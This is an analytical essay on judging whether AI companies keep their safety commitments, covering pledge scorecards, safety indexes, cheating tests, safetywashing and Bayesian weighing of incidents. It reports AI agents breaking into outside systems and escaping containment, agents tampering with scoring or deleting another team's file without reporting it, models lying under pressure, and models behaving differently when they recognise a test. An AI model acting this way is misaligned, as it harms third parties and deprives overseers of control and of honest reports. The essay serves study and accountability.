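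Casar's letter shows how a mistake can turn into a question of integrity. He criticised the original lapse, noting that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic would have caught the incidents by itself. But he concluded from the missing answers that the company wasn't taking the incidents seriously enough. Anthropic published much more on 9 September, a week after his letter, but it had already promised a further investigation, so the letter may have made little difference.

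### Too many causes at once

On 10 August, Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against AI companies that didn't slow down. Eight days later, OpenAI announced that it was slowing down, and TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) raises the question of how much the threat influenced the decision. It probably didn't influence the two-week pause in training, which had already ended when OpenAI announced it and so must have begun by about 4 August, before the threat. The threat could still have affected when and how OpenAI told the public.

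It is usually harder to tell from the dates what changed people's trust. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. Coxon resigned a week later. The next day, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in and withdrew its explanation of the first three. By 11 September, OpenAI's customers were using Astra. Anyone who became more worried about AI that month could have been reacting to a lapse, a warning or a more powerful model. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin attributes the sudden alarm to both the incidents and the researchers' warnings.

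Comparing companies would help a little. Suppose trust in Anthropic fell from 50% to 42% over the summer, while trust in Google, which announced no break-in, fell from 50% to 45%. News about AI in general might explain five of the eight points Anthropic lost, and its own conduct the other three. But one company's lapse can reduce trust in the whole industry, so three points would probably understate the effect of Anthropic's conduct. An experiment that showed randomly chosen people different accounts of the same incident would avoid this problem.

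### What a reputation for safety buys

Safety commitments can also give a company more freedom. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. He wrote this in June, days after the government forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. He sympathises with cynics who think Anthropic's warnings are marketing, but accepts that its cautious release of Mythos may have been justified.

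Thompson's argument is mainly about how Anthropic sees itself rather than how much others trust it. A company convinced that it is more careful than its rivals can regard almost any commercial success as good for safety, because it believes the money and influence would otherwise go to a worse company. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, similarly criticizes a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Coxon told Axios that what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China could help justify pushing ahead. If they are right, sincere people may excuse their own lapses too easily, and proof of their sincerity won't reassure anyone.

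A safety reputation probably also earns trust from outsiders. Amodei says it attracts recruits, and even the critics, in their statement, accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, which suggests they think it works. That trust gives the company some protection after a mistake, because people who believe it is careful will be more likely to blame bad luck.

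A reputation for safety gives a company much less protection when it weakens a promise. *The MisAnthropic Statement* describes Anthropic's rivals as racing too, but singles out Anthropic because it presents itself as an AI safety company. No comparable coalition formed against xAI when it broke its limit on lying. Companies that see this may decide to promise less.

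## Scoring companies against their promises

Reputation is a poor way to judge which companies keep their promises, because people are harshest on the companies that promise most. An outsider can do better by taking each promise separately. They can quote its exact words, decide what would count as keeping it, collect the public evidence, give a score, and note what nobody outside the company can see. It helps to follow this order, because someone who reads the evidence first will be tempted to pick a standard that their favourite company meets.

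### One promise from start to finish

In the 2023 White House pledge, companies promised to protect their model weights by limiting access "to those whose job function requires it", setting up "a robust insider threat detection program", and keeping the weights in "an appropriately secure environment".

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these words into three yes-or-no questions. A company earns a point on each if its own public documents, as of the end of 2024, show that it did what it promised. Press reports and leaks don't count. The first three rows below give the results for the four frontier developers that signed (xAI didn't), and the other rows score them in three ways.

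| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure environment | Yes | Yes | No evidence | No evidence |
| Insider threat programme | Yes | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Limited access | No evidence | Yes | Yes | No evidence |
| Score if no evidence counts as failure | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Score if no evidence counts as missing | 100% | 100% | 100% | No score |
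| Possible range | 67–100% | 67–100% | 33–100% | 0–100% |

"No evidence" covers companies that published nothing relevant and companies whose documents had too little detail to earn the point. It doesn't mean anyone caught them breaking the promise.

The last step is to record what the evidence can't show. A "yes" means that the company describes a programme, which might not be able to catch a thief. Anthropic earned its insider point on documents from 2024. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard, which no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders. It would probably still earn the point today, because it could still have a programme. OpenAI might run an excellent programme without mentioning it.

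### When there is no evidence

Wang and colleagues count missing evidence as failure. Leaving out questions without evidence would make the scores useless, because companies rarely publish proof that they broke a promise. Nearly every company with any evidence would get 100%.

Counting undocumented promises as broken gives a poor estimate of how many promises a company keeps, and so does leaving them out of the score. Suppose two companies each keep six promises out of ten. The first publishes evidence on all ten, including its four failures, and scores 60% under either method. The second publishes evidence only for three promises it kept, so it scores 30% if the other seven count as broken and 100% if they are left out. Counting undocumented promises as broken therefore favours companies that publish more, while leaving them out favours companies that publish only good news.

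Counting silence as failure gives companies a reason to publish. But only one of the eight White House commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies should provide public evidence for such prominent public promises. That seems right, as long as readers understand that a company with a low score may have kept promises it hasn't shown it kept. Giving a range, like the one in the table, avoids this confusion.

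A company's silence is also stronger evidence of failure for some promises than for others. The pledge included rewards for outsiders who report flaws, which work only if outsiders know about them, whereas a company can run an insider threat programme in secret. Suppose half of all companies have each of these, and that 95% of those with a reward scheme publicise it, but only 30% of those with an insider programme do. Then a company that publishes nothing about a reward scheme has about a 5% chance of having one, compared with 41% for an insider programme. A scorer could reasonably treat silence about a reward scheme as failure and silence about an insider programme as unknown.

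### The White House pledges

The full study covers 16 companies and 30 questions. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta got 67% and Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%.

Protecting model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17%, but one of its tables gives 23% because it scores Palantir at 100%, while the text scores it at 0%. Much of the low score may be due to companies' caution about disclosing their security measures, and several of the companies hardly develop models at all.

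The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images. Many companies earned these points because they don't make either. A company passes if a promise doesn't apply to it and fails if it discloses nothing, and both rules affect the averages a good deal.

The order at the top means very little, because OpenAI leads Anthropic by a single question out of 30. Three of the six points Anthropic missed were for a commitment to help with "society's greatest challenges", where the questions covered topics such as research on climate change and education for workers. Without those three questions, Anthropic would score 89% and OpenAI 85%.

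Two people scored every question separately and agreed on 76% of them before discussing the rest. They would have agreed on about half by tossing coins, so the scoring left a lot of room for judgement, largely because the pledge is vague. For example, companies promised to protect children without specifying how. Meta earned that point through its work with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Wang and colleagues chose to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the promise, which makes the scoring consistent but generous.

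### The Future of Life Institute's grades

In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* covered the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the latest edition of the institute's regular scorecard. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce catastrophic risks from technology.

The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, so the grades don't account for the break-ins later that summer. It also sent companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, and so on down to 0 for an F.

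| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
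| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

("Existential safety" means preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.)

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, which is the retreat in Axios' headline. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Meta's retreat stands out because its 2025 framework had been the strictest about stopping.

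The overall grades barely reflect any of this, mainly because safety frameworks count for only a small part of them. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025), then removed its pause clause and scored 2.66 in a later edition. Even if every reviewer had cut its grade for safety frameworks by a full letter, its overall score would have fallen by only 0.17. Of the seven companies in both editions, six improved and xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65. The institute has added indicators since 2025, so small changes don't mean much. The Index measures how careful a company seems overall, so someone who wants to know whether it kept a particular promise has to read the comments.

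Some of those comments are more useful than the grades. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The company would still pass a checklist for the White House pledge, which was about testing before release, even though its staff had been using a model that outsiders hadn't finished testing. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

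Missing evidence also made scoring difficult. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers gave the companies a little credit for this, while others thought there was nothing to grade.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This objection is fair for some indicators. One measures whether a company stops customers from training away a model's safeguards, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But a company that publishes weights can still publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral has neither.

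Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its worries. This probably affects how harsh the grades are more than how the companies rank. A few indicators seem out of place. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could keep all its promises and still disagree with that statement.

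### The Seoul pledge and the EU code

One promise in the Seoul pledge, to publish a safety framework by February 2025, is very easy to score. Seven of the nine companies in the Index signed the pledge. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published on time. xAI published a draft in February that was mostly placeholders, and Gallagher counts its fuller August version as six months late. Mistral and Z.ai (which signed under its old name, Zhipu) still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

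The reviewers slightly raised the grades of companies without a framework if they had signed relevant safety commitments. A score for promise-keeping should instead be lower for those companies. Mistral and Z.ai broke the Seoul pledge by publishing nothing, while DeepSeek broke no promise because it never signed.

A more important Seoul promise was not to develop or release a model if the company couldn't keep the model's risk below an intolerable level. The promise made no exception for when rivals are careless, so frameworks that now include such an exception are hard to reconcile with it. A company can rewrite its own policy, but it made the Seoul pledge jointly with fifteen others. Because each company decides what is intolerable, nobody can show that a company has broken this promise, and a scorer would have to mark it "can't tell".

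The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more detailed. The Index gave reviewers the code's text as background and records whether each company signed it, but doesn't score companies against it line by line. Signing is only a promise to comply, so that indicator doesn't show whether companies do. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 but that outside checks on compliance remained limited.

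Even a clear pass can be unimpressive. After breaking its 50% limit on lying, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher reports met the limit but still lied 49% of the time under pressure.

### What the models do

Another approach is to test the models and ignore the documents. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 20 models.

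*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or oversteps a limit it should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

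The table combines figures from Gray Swan's page with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
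| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These results partly agree with the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI do well on both and xAI does badly on both, although OpenAI beats Anthropic in these results. But Google's models range from 8% to nearly 63%, too widely for any single grade to describe, so a customer couldn't use the company's C to judge the cheaper Flash model.

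Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models fared worst overall. Several were near the bottom on cheating, but the two worst models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are closed.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, reaches a similar result by comparing how much it costs to get past the safeguards of four models. The safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held up, while those on xAI's and Google's were cheap to break.

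In the cheating test, five runs of each of the 25 scenarios would make 125 runs. One case of cheating would then give a score of 0.8% and five would give 4%, a gap that chance could easily produce. Some scenarios must have several variants, so there were more runs than that, but Astra's lead over Fable is still much less certain than the lead of either over Grok. The average also hides whether a model's cheating is concentrated in one scenario or spread across many. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so could a model that cheated occasionally in all of them, but the first has a single fault that its developer could probably find and fix.

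The tracker also omits much that matters when judging a company. It counts runs, so a trivial shortcut counts as much as a destructive one. It covers released models doing ordinary work, not situations like OpenAI's hacking exercise in July, which involved hundreds of unreleased agents. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. And no developer promised a particular rate of cheating, so even a very bad score doesn't break a promise.

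*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) gives the usual reason to care about shortcuts on dull tasks in its headline. Anthropic's experiment with 80 faulty training environments supports it, since a model that learned to cheat there also attacked other systems in simulations. The experiment shows that cheating can spread to worse behaviour, but not that a model with an 8% cheating rate is ten times as dangerous as one with a 0.8% rate.

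Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also stops outsiders from checking them. OpenAI's models took the first four places, and Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its safety committee. There's no sign that his role influenced the results, and Gray Swan publishes a policy on its independence, but a second tester should repeat the comparison. The UK AI Security Institute already measures cheating in its own evaluations. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes using an AI monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions, and treats the measured rates as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases.

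### When companies grade themselves

Companies also publish their own accounts of how well they're keeping their commitments. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page lists each pledge beside what the company has done about it. Wang and colleagues recommend that other developers do the same. The page saves outsiders most of the work of finding evidence and shows which pledges have little listed beside them.

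Companies' own scores are less reliable. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models kept its promise to share information with governments and other companies. Wang and colleagues gave it credit for public reporting instead, because the promise was to share more than the public gets. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but never specified that they covered flaws in its AI.

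Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in an annual series, is more ambitious. It measures the company against the public purpose in its charter. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith" and promises concrete proof. The report ends with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* has five headings, which Anthropic calls pillars. Each describes a goal that Anthropic doesn't claim to have reached. The first is "The technical problems of AI safety are solved." Others are that safety becomes a universal practice backed by law, and that everyone shares in AI's benefits. On the report's web page, the democracy pillar includes democracies leading in AI. Mowshowitz nevertheless gave part of an October post the heading "The Technical Problems of AI Safety Are Not Solved".

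Goals this broad are nearly impossible to score. If democracies keep their lead, it will be hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to Anthropic, and losing that lead wouldn't mean Anthropic had broken its word. Anthropic accepts that it controls only some of these outcomes. The foreword's evidence is mostly about the benefits of Claude, such as helping the World Health Organization's Africa office write its reports on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't show whether the company kept its safety commitments. The dated goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap are a much better basis for a checklist, although Anthropic grades itself on those too.

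Self-grading can go wrong even in an honest company. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, as saying that under the old rules there was an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," because admitting to those capabilities could have forced a slowdown. Karnofsky, who was there, doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls, but outsiders have only the published grade to judge by.

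Gallagher's remedy comes from financial accounting. A company's auditor checks its accounts against standards written by an independent board, which a government regulator oversees. An auditor who checked an AI company against the company's own framework would often have to pass it, however weak the framework was. Gallagher points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which the government would choose the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to develop technical methods for achieving them. Whoever checked that companies were using those methods would also need a rule for handling missing evidence. Unlike Wang and colleagues, though, they might be able to have a regulator force the company to provide it.

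## Weighing incidents against published safety research

Anthropic and OpenAI had the most serious publicly known AI incidents of 2026, and they also publish a lot of safety research. Critics and defenders of either company therefore have plenty of evidence to cite. To weigh the two kinds of evidence, an observer has to ask how likely each would be if the company were careful or careless.

Published research shows that a company employs skilled people, pays for their experiments and lets them share at least some of the results, but not that managers act on those results when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI had software that reads a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on the tests in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had described milder forms of reckless behaviour in its system cards and released those models anyway. Research is better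 evidence of care when an outsider can connect it to a decision. For example, OpenAI stopped some of its work on Astra because its tests couldn't rule out the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

### Safetywashing

Some work that companies call safety research mostly measures how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) define the term as passing off improvements in general ability as improvements in safety, and examine how easily popular safety benchmarks allow it.

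They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most. This sum is a model's capabilities score, and it captured about 71% of the variation among the models. Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and 0% means they are unrelated.

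MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences, correlated with capability at 79% and 62%. Their correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same. The tests of general ability correlated with one another at 68% on average, and Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low. A company could therefore raise its score on either benchmark by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on alignment.

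This finding is narrower than the word "safetywashing" suggests. Both benchmarks measure which answers people (or an AI judge) prefer, so they shouldn't be expected to show whether a model would help build a weapon. A more capable model may also be safer in some ways, for instance by making fewer careless mistakes. The objection is that ordinary development would have brought that improvement anyway. A benchmark that has a low correlation with capability can still be a bad benchmark.

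The models in the study, such as Llama 3, are far weaker than today's, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But for any new result, an observer can still ask whether a larger model with no extra safety work would have improved as much. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its break-ins, two newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Some of that improvement may come from safety training and some from greater general ability, and the two percentages alone don't show how much each contributed.

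A newer problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic looked inside the model during automated audits of its behaviour and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. For three earlier models, the figures were between 32% and 36%. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does.

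The effect could be small or very large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all tests, but never when it suspects a test. Its rate in the 57% of transcripts where it didn't suspect one would then be about 1.8%, a modest correction. But if it suspected a test in 95% of the most dangerous scenarios, its rate of misbehaviour in those scenarios when it suspected nothing would be 20 times the measured rate. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the 43% figure, since most readers would not have known to ask for it.

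### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine research and incidents:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the company is careful ÷ chance if it is careless)

Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a company is careful, and that 90% of careful companies publish safety research while 60% of careless ones do. (These numbers are invented.) If the company publishes, the odds that it is careful are multiplied by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, which raises the chance from 50% to 60%. The evidence is weak because careless companies also have good reasons to publish, such as attracting researchers.

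Suppose that in a given year a careful company has a 20% chance of an incident and reports it itself 90% of the time, while a careless company has a 60% chance of an incident and reports it 20% of the time. The chance of a self-reported incident is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the careful company and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the careless one. A self-reported incident is therefore evidence that the company is careful, by a factor of 1.5. The careless company is 3 times as likely to have an incident, but the careful company is 4.5 times as likely to report one that happens.

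The chance that a company conceals the incident and outsiders find it is 0.02 if the company is careful and 0.48 if it is careless, so this outcome is 24 times as likely from a careless company. Starting from even odds, the chance that the company is careful falls to 4%. Publishing research raises it to only about 6%.

These figures depend on outsiders eventually finding every hidden incident. If they find only half, whichever kind of company hid it, a discovered cover-up still points to a careless company by a factor of 24, but a clean record is weaker evidence of care. A careful company would appear to have had no incident 81% of the time and a careless one 64% of the time, a factor of only 1.3. On these numbers, confessing to an incident is better evidence of care than having no known incidents whenever outsiders find less than about 71% of what companies hide.

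The conclusion about self-reported incidents is quite fragile, as changing the inputs shows:

| Situation | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Which it favours | Chance the company is careful, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.18 | 0.12 | Careful, by 1.5 | 60% |
| Careless companies report 30% of their incidents | 0.18 | 0.18 | Neither | 50% |
| They report 40%, because a rival has just confessed | 0.18 | 0.24 | Careless, by 1.3 | 43% |
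| They report 80%, because a victim has already noticed | 0.18 | 0.48 | Careless, by 2.7 | 27% |
| The incident is severe, and happens to 5% of careful companies and 40% of careless ones | 0.045 | 0.08 | Careless, by 1.8 | 36% |
| The accident is of a new kind, and happens to 50% of careful companies and 60% of careless ones | 0.45 | 0.12 | Careful, by 3.8 | 79% |

The result reverses if careless companies report more than 30% of their incidents, or if they are more than 4.5 times as likely as careful ones to have an incident. Anthropic's July disclosure is closest to the third row, because Anthropic began its search in response to OpenAI's announcement.

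The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who begins 80% sure that a company is careful ends at 86% after a self-reported incident, while someone who begins at 20% ends at 27%. Both become more confident in the company but still disagree, which may be why arguments about these companies rarely end when new evidence arrives.

### Correcting for severity, delay and repetition

The table already includes one correction for severity, but an observer also has to decide how to measure severity. The damage an incident could have caused is usually better evidence of how careful the company was than the damage it did cause, which often depends on luck. For example, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #192* that in October security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, the chat system its staff use, through flaws in other companies' software. He calls it the scariest of the recent hacks,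 although the intruders were testers rather than criminals.

A company can also report an incident too late to deserve much credit. Suppose that 80% of careful companies that report an incident do so within a month of discovering it, compared with 40% of careless ones. A prompt report then doubles the factor of 1.5 in the original example to 3. A late report divides it by 3, giving 0.5, so the incident now counts against the company. The delay should be measured from when the company discovered the incident.

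A fault that returns after a company claims to have fixed it should count heavily against the company. If a fault returns at 10% of careful companies and 40% of careless ones, its return multiplies the odds that the company is careless by 4, which is enough to turn a self-reported incident from mildly good news into bad news. But an observer should check that it is the same fault. In OpenAI's September escape, containment failed again, but the earlier failure of detection did not recur.

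### Evidence that isn't independent

Multiplying the factors for everything a company has done overcounts related evidence. Eight research papers at 1.5 each would give a factor of about 26, enough to cancel a concealed incident. But a company that sets up a research department will publish many papers, so the eighth adds almost no evidence beyond the first. Anthropic's three July cases also count for less than three separate failures, because they happened in similar exercises with the same open connection.

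A company's documents about itself also share a weakness: the company chooses what goes in them, and publishing more of them doesn't change that. In a passage on outside evaluators, Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Risk Report*, on the company's August report, is a good example of how to read such a document. Some of Anthropic's disclosures alarmed him, but he came away with a moderately more positive view of the company because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected Anthropic to reveal them all. He notes that this reasoning, which the worked example also uses, holds only if Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst. METR later found that the public version was more reassuring about the speed of AI research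 than the private one. This makes the condition harder to take for granted, though it doesn't show that Anthropic hid the worst.

Outside evidence should count for more because the company doesn't choose all of it. Anthropic can't block the conclusions of METR's evaluators, so a favourable finding from them should count for more than the same finding from Anthropic. But Anthropic can redact the evidence behind that finding, so it should count for less than it would if Anthropic had no such power.

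### Three incidents in 141,000 runs

Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. That rate isn't a reliable measure of how safe its tests were.

Three incidents are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If incidents happened independently at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number would be about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true rate could be anywhere from one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. Even this range is too narrow, because the incidents weren't independent. They involved six runs, four of them by the same model against the same company. Counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate to about one in 23,500.

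The choice of denominator matters far more. A model can't attack a real company from a test that has no route to the internet, so including sealed tests lowers the incident rate without making anyone safer. If only 2,000 of the runs had an open connection, three incidents would be a rate of one in 667. To judge how the models behave when they have the opportunity to attack, one needs to know how many runs had an open connection.

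Anthropic's second search shows how misleading the choice of denominator can be. It covered about 481 million records and confirmed four incidents, or about one in 120 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of about 2,600 from the first search, even though Anthropic had found one more break-in. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, which deliberately provided internet access, Mythos 5 affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, about one in five. All these fractions are correct, but they measure different things, and only the last comes close to showing what Mythos 5 does when it can reach the internet.

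Comparing companies this way is even harder, because the number of incidents depends on what an observer counts. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is one incident if they count victims, and about 700 if they count the agents that took part.

A company that grows to run ten times as many tests, with the same precautions, should expect ten times as many incidents, so a raw count would make it look less careful than before. But it would also break into other people's systems ten times as often. To keep the number of victims steady, it would have to cut its rate of incidents per test by 90%. An observer should therefore use that rate to judge how carefully a company works, and the count to judge whether that is careful enough for its size.

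### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026, a critic and the head of Anthropic each put together a list of evidence about the company. Nathan Calvin is chief strategy officer of Encode AI, an advocacy group. After Anthropic's draft AI bill leaked, he wrote on 19 October that its response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Dario Amodei replied at length two days later, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange. These were Calvin's nine items:

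| Calvin's item | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a team designing its own chips | Ordinary business |
| It made deals for $500 billion of computing | Ordinary business |
| Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development | Ordinary business |
| It spends heavily on computing to speed up AI research | Ordinary business |
| It dropped its promise to stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that risks were under control | Defended as necessary flexibility |
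| It created a weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on internal use | Defended as necessary flexibility |
| It told Congress that Claude's break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retracted this | Could have handled it better |
| It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have handled it better |
| It gave Congress a draft bill that would override parts of state law and make dangerous models hard to block | Could have handled it better |

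Amodei takes responsibility for the last three, but argues that a company shouldn't expect to make no mistakes.

He answered by listing nine decisions from the same year, which he says hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and other state laws, put very strict biological safeguards on its models, and delayed Mythos. It published an essay on AI policy, clashed with the US Department of War, supported export controls, and refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. It also published long risk reports and system cards, and contributed 5% in stock to a public benefit fund. He thinks these decisions "far outweigh" Calvin's list.

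Some details support him. According to Constantin, he said that rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards to win customers, and that the company had blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. He wrote of the Mythos delay, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

Amodei acknowledges that a cynic could find another motive for each decision. Export controls hold back Chinese competitors, for instance, and publishing an essay requires very little sacrifice. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions required sacrifices and doesn't think any of them was a scheme, but he believes other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

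If each of the nine decisions were 1.5 times as likely at a careful company as at a careless one, and all were independent, together they would multiply the odds that the company is careful by 38. They aren't independent, since a wish to please security officials in Washington could explain both decisions about China. Amodei also chose which decisions to list. A company that makes hundreds of important decisions a year can probably find nine good ones, just as a critic can find nine bad ones, so comparing the lengths of the two lists is useless. An observer should look for the items that would be most surprising if the company were careless, or if it were careful.

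By that standard, the first four of Calvin's items do little to distinguish Anthropic from a careful company that also wants to lead. Any leading developer buys a lot of computing power. The 26% figure is public only because Anthropic measured and published it, so holding it against the company would discourage others from measuring. But Amodei's answer doesn't address part of Calvin's complaint. If building faster is itself dangerous, it is still dangerous when every developer does it.

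The strongest items on Amodei's list are the biological safeguards and the Mythos delay, because they affected products that Anthropic could have sold. The contribution to the fund may be generous, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do with a dangerous model. On Calvin's side, the weakened promise and the letter to Congress seem the most serious. The letter gave lawmakers an explanation that favoured the company, which later had to withdraw it.

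Amodei is right that the ideal number of mistakes isn't zero, since a company that never made one would probably be moving too cautiously to achieve much. But all three of the mistakes he concedes favored Anthropic's commercial interests. If honest mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt the company, all three would help it one time in eight. That isn't very surprising, especially since Calvin was looking for mistakes of this kind. It would be much more worrying if the next several also favored the company.

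The draft bill is the hardest item to judge. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the company wanted the Commerce Department to ask a court to block a dangerous model, using an independent evaluator's assessment as evidence. He wanted courts to apply a meaningful standard so that officials couldn't abuse the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that the government has to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He also notes that the developer would pick the evaluator, who would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

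Mowshowitz's argument about speed and Cimino's about abuse both seem right. Washington had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June under a process with no published standard, so the company had a reason other than greed to want courts involved. A bill could address both concerns by allowing an immediate block that expires unless a court confirms it within days. Cimino promised to revise the language on state law and accepted that the bar for blocking a model couldn't be so high that nobody ever used the power. If the next draft makes these changes, it will be better evidence than his explanation.

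### Better than its rivals, or good enough?

Mowshowitz concludes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives" and still "insufficient to meet the moment". These are separate judgements, and much of the disagreement between Calvin and Amodei comes from mixing them. Amodei's list mostly supports the claim that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, while Calvin's is mostly about whether it is careful enough.

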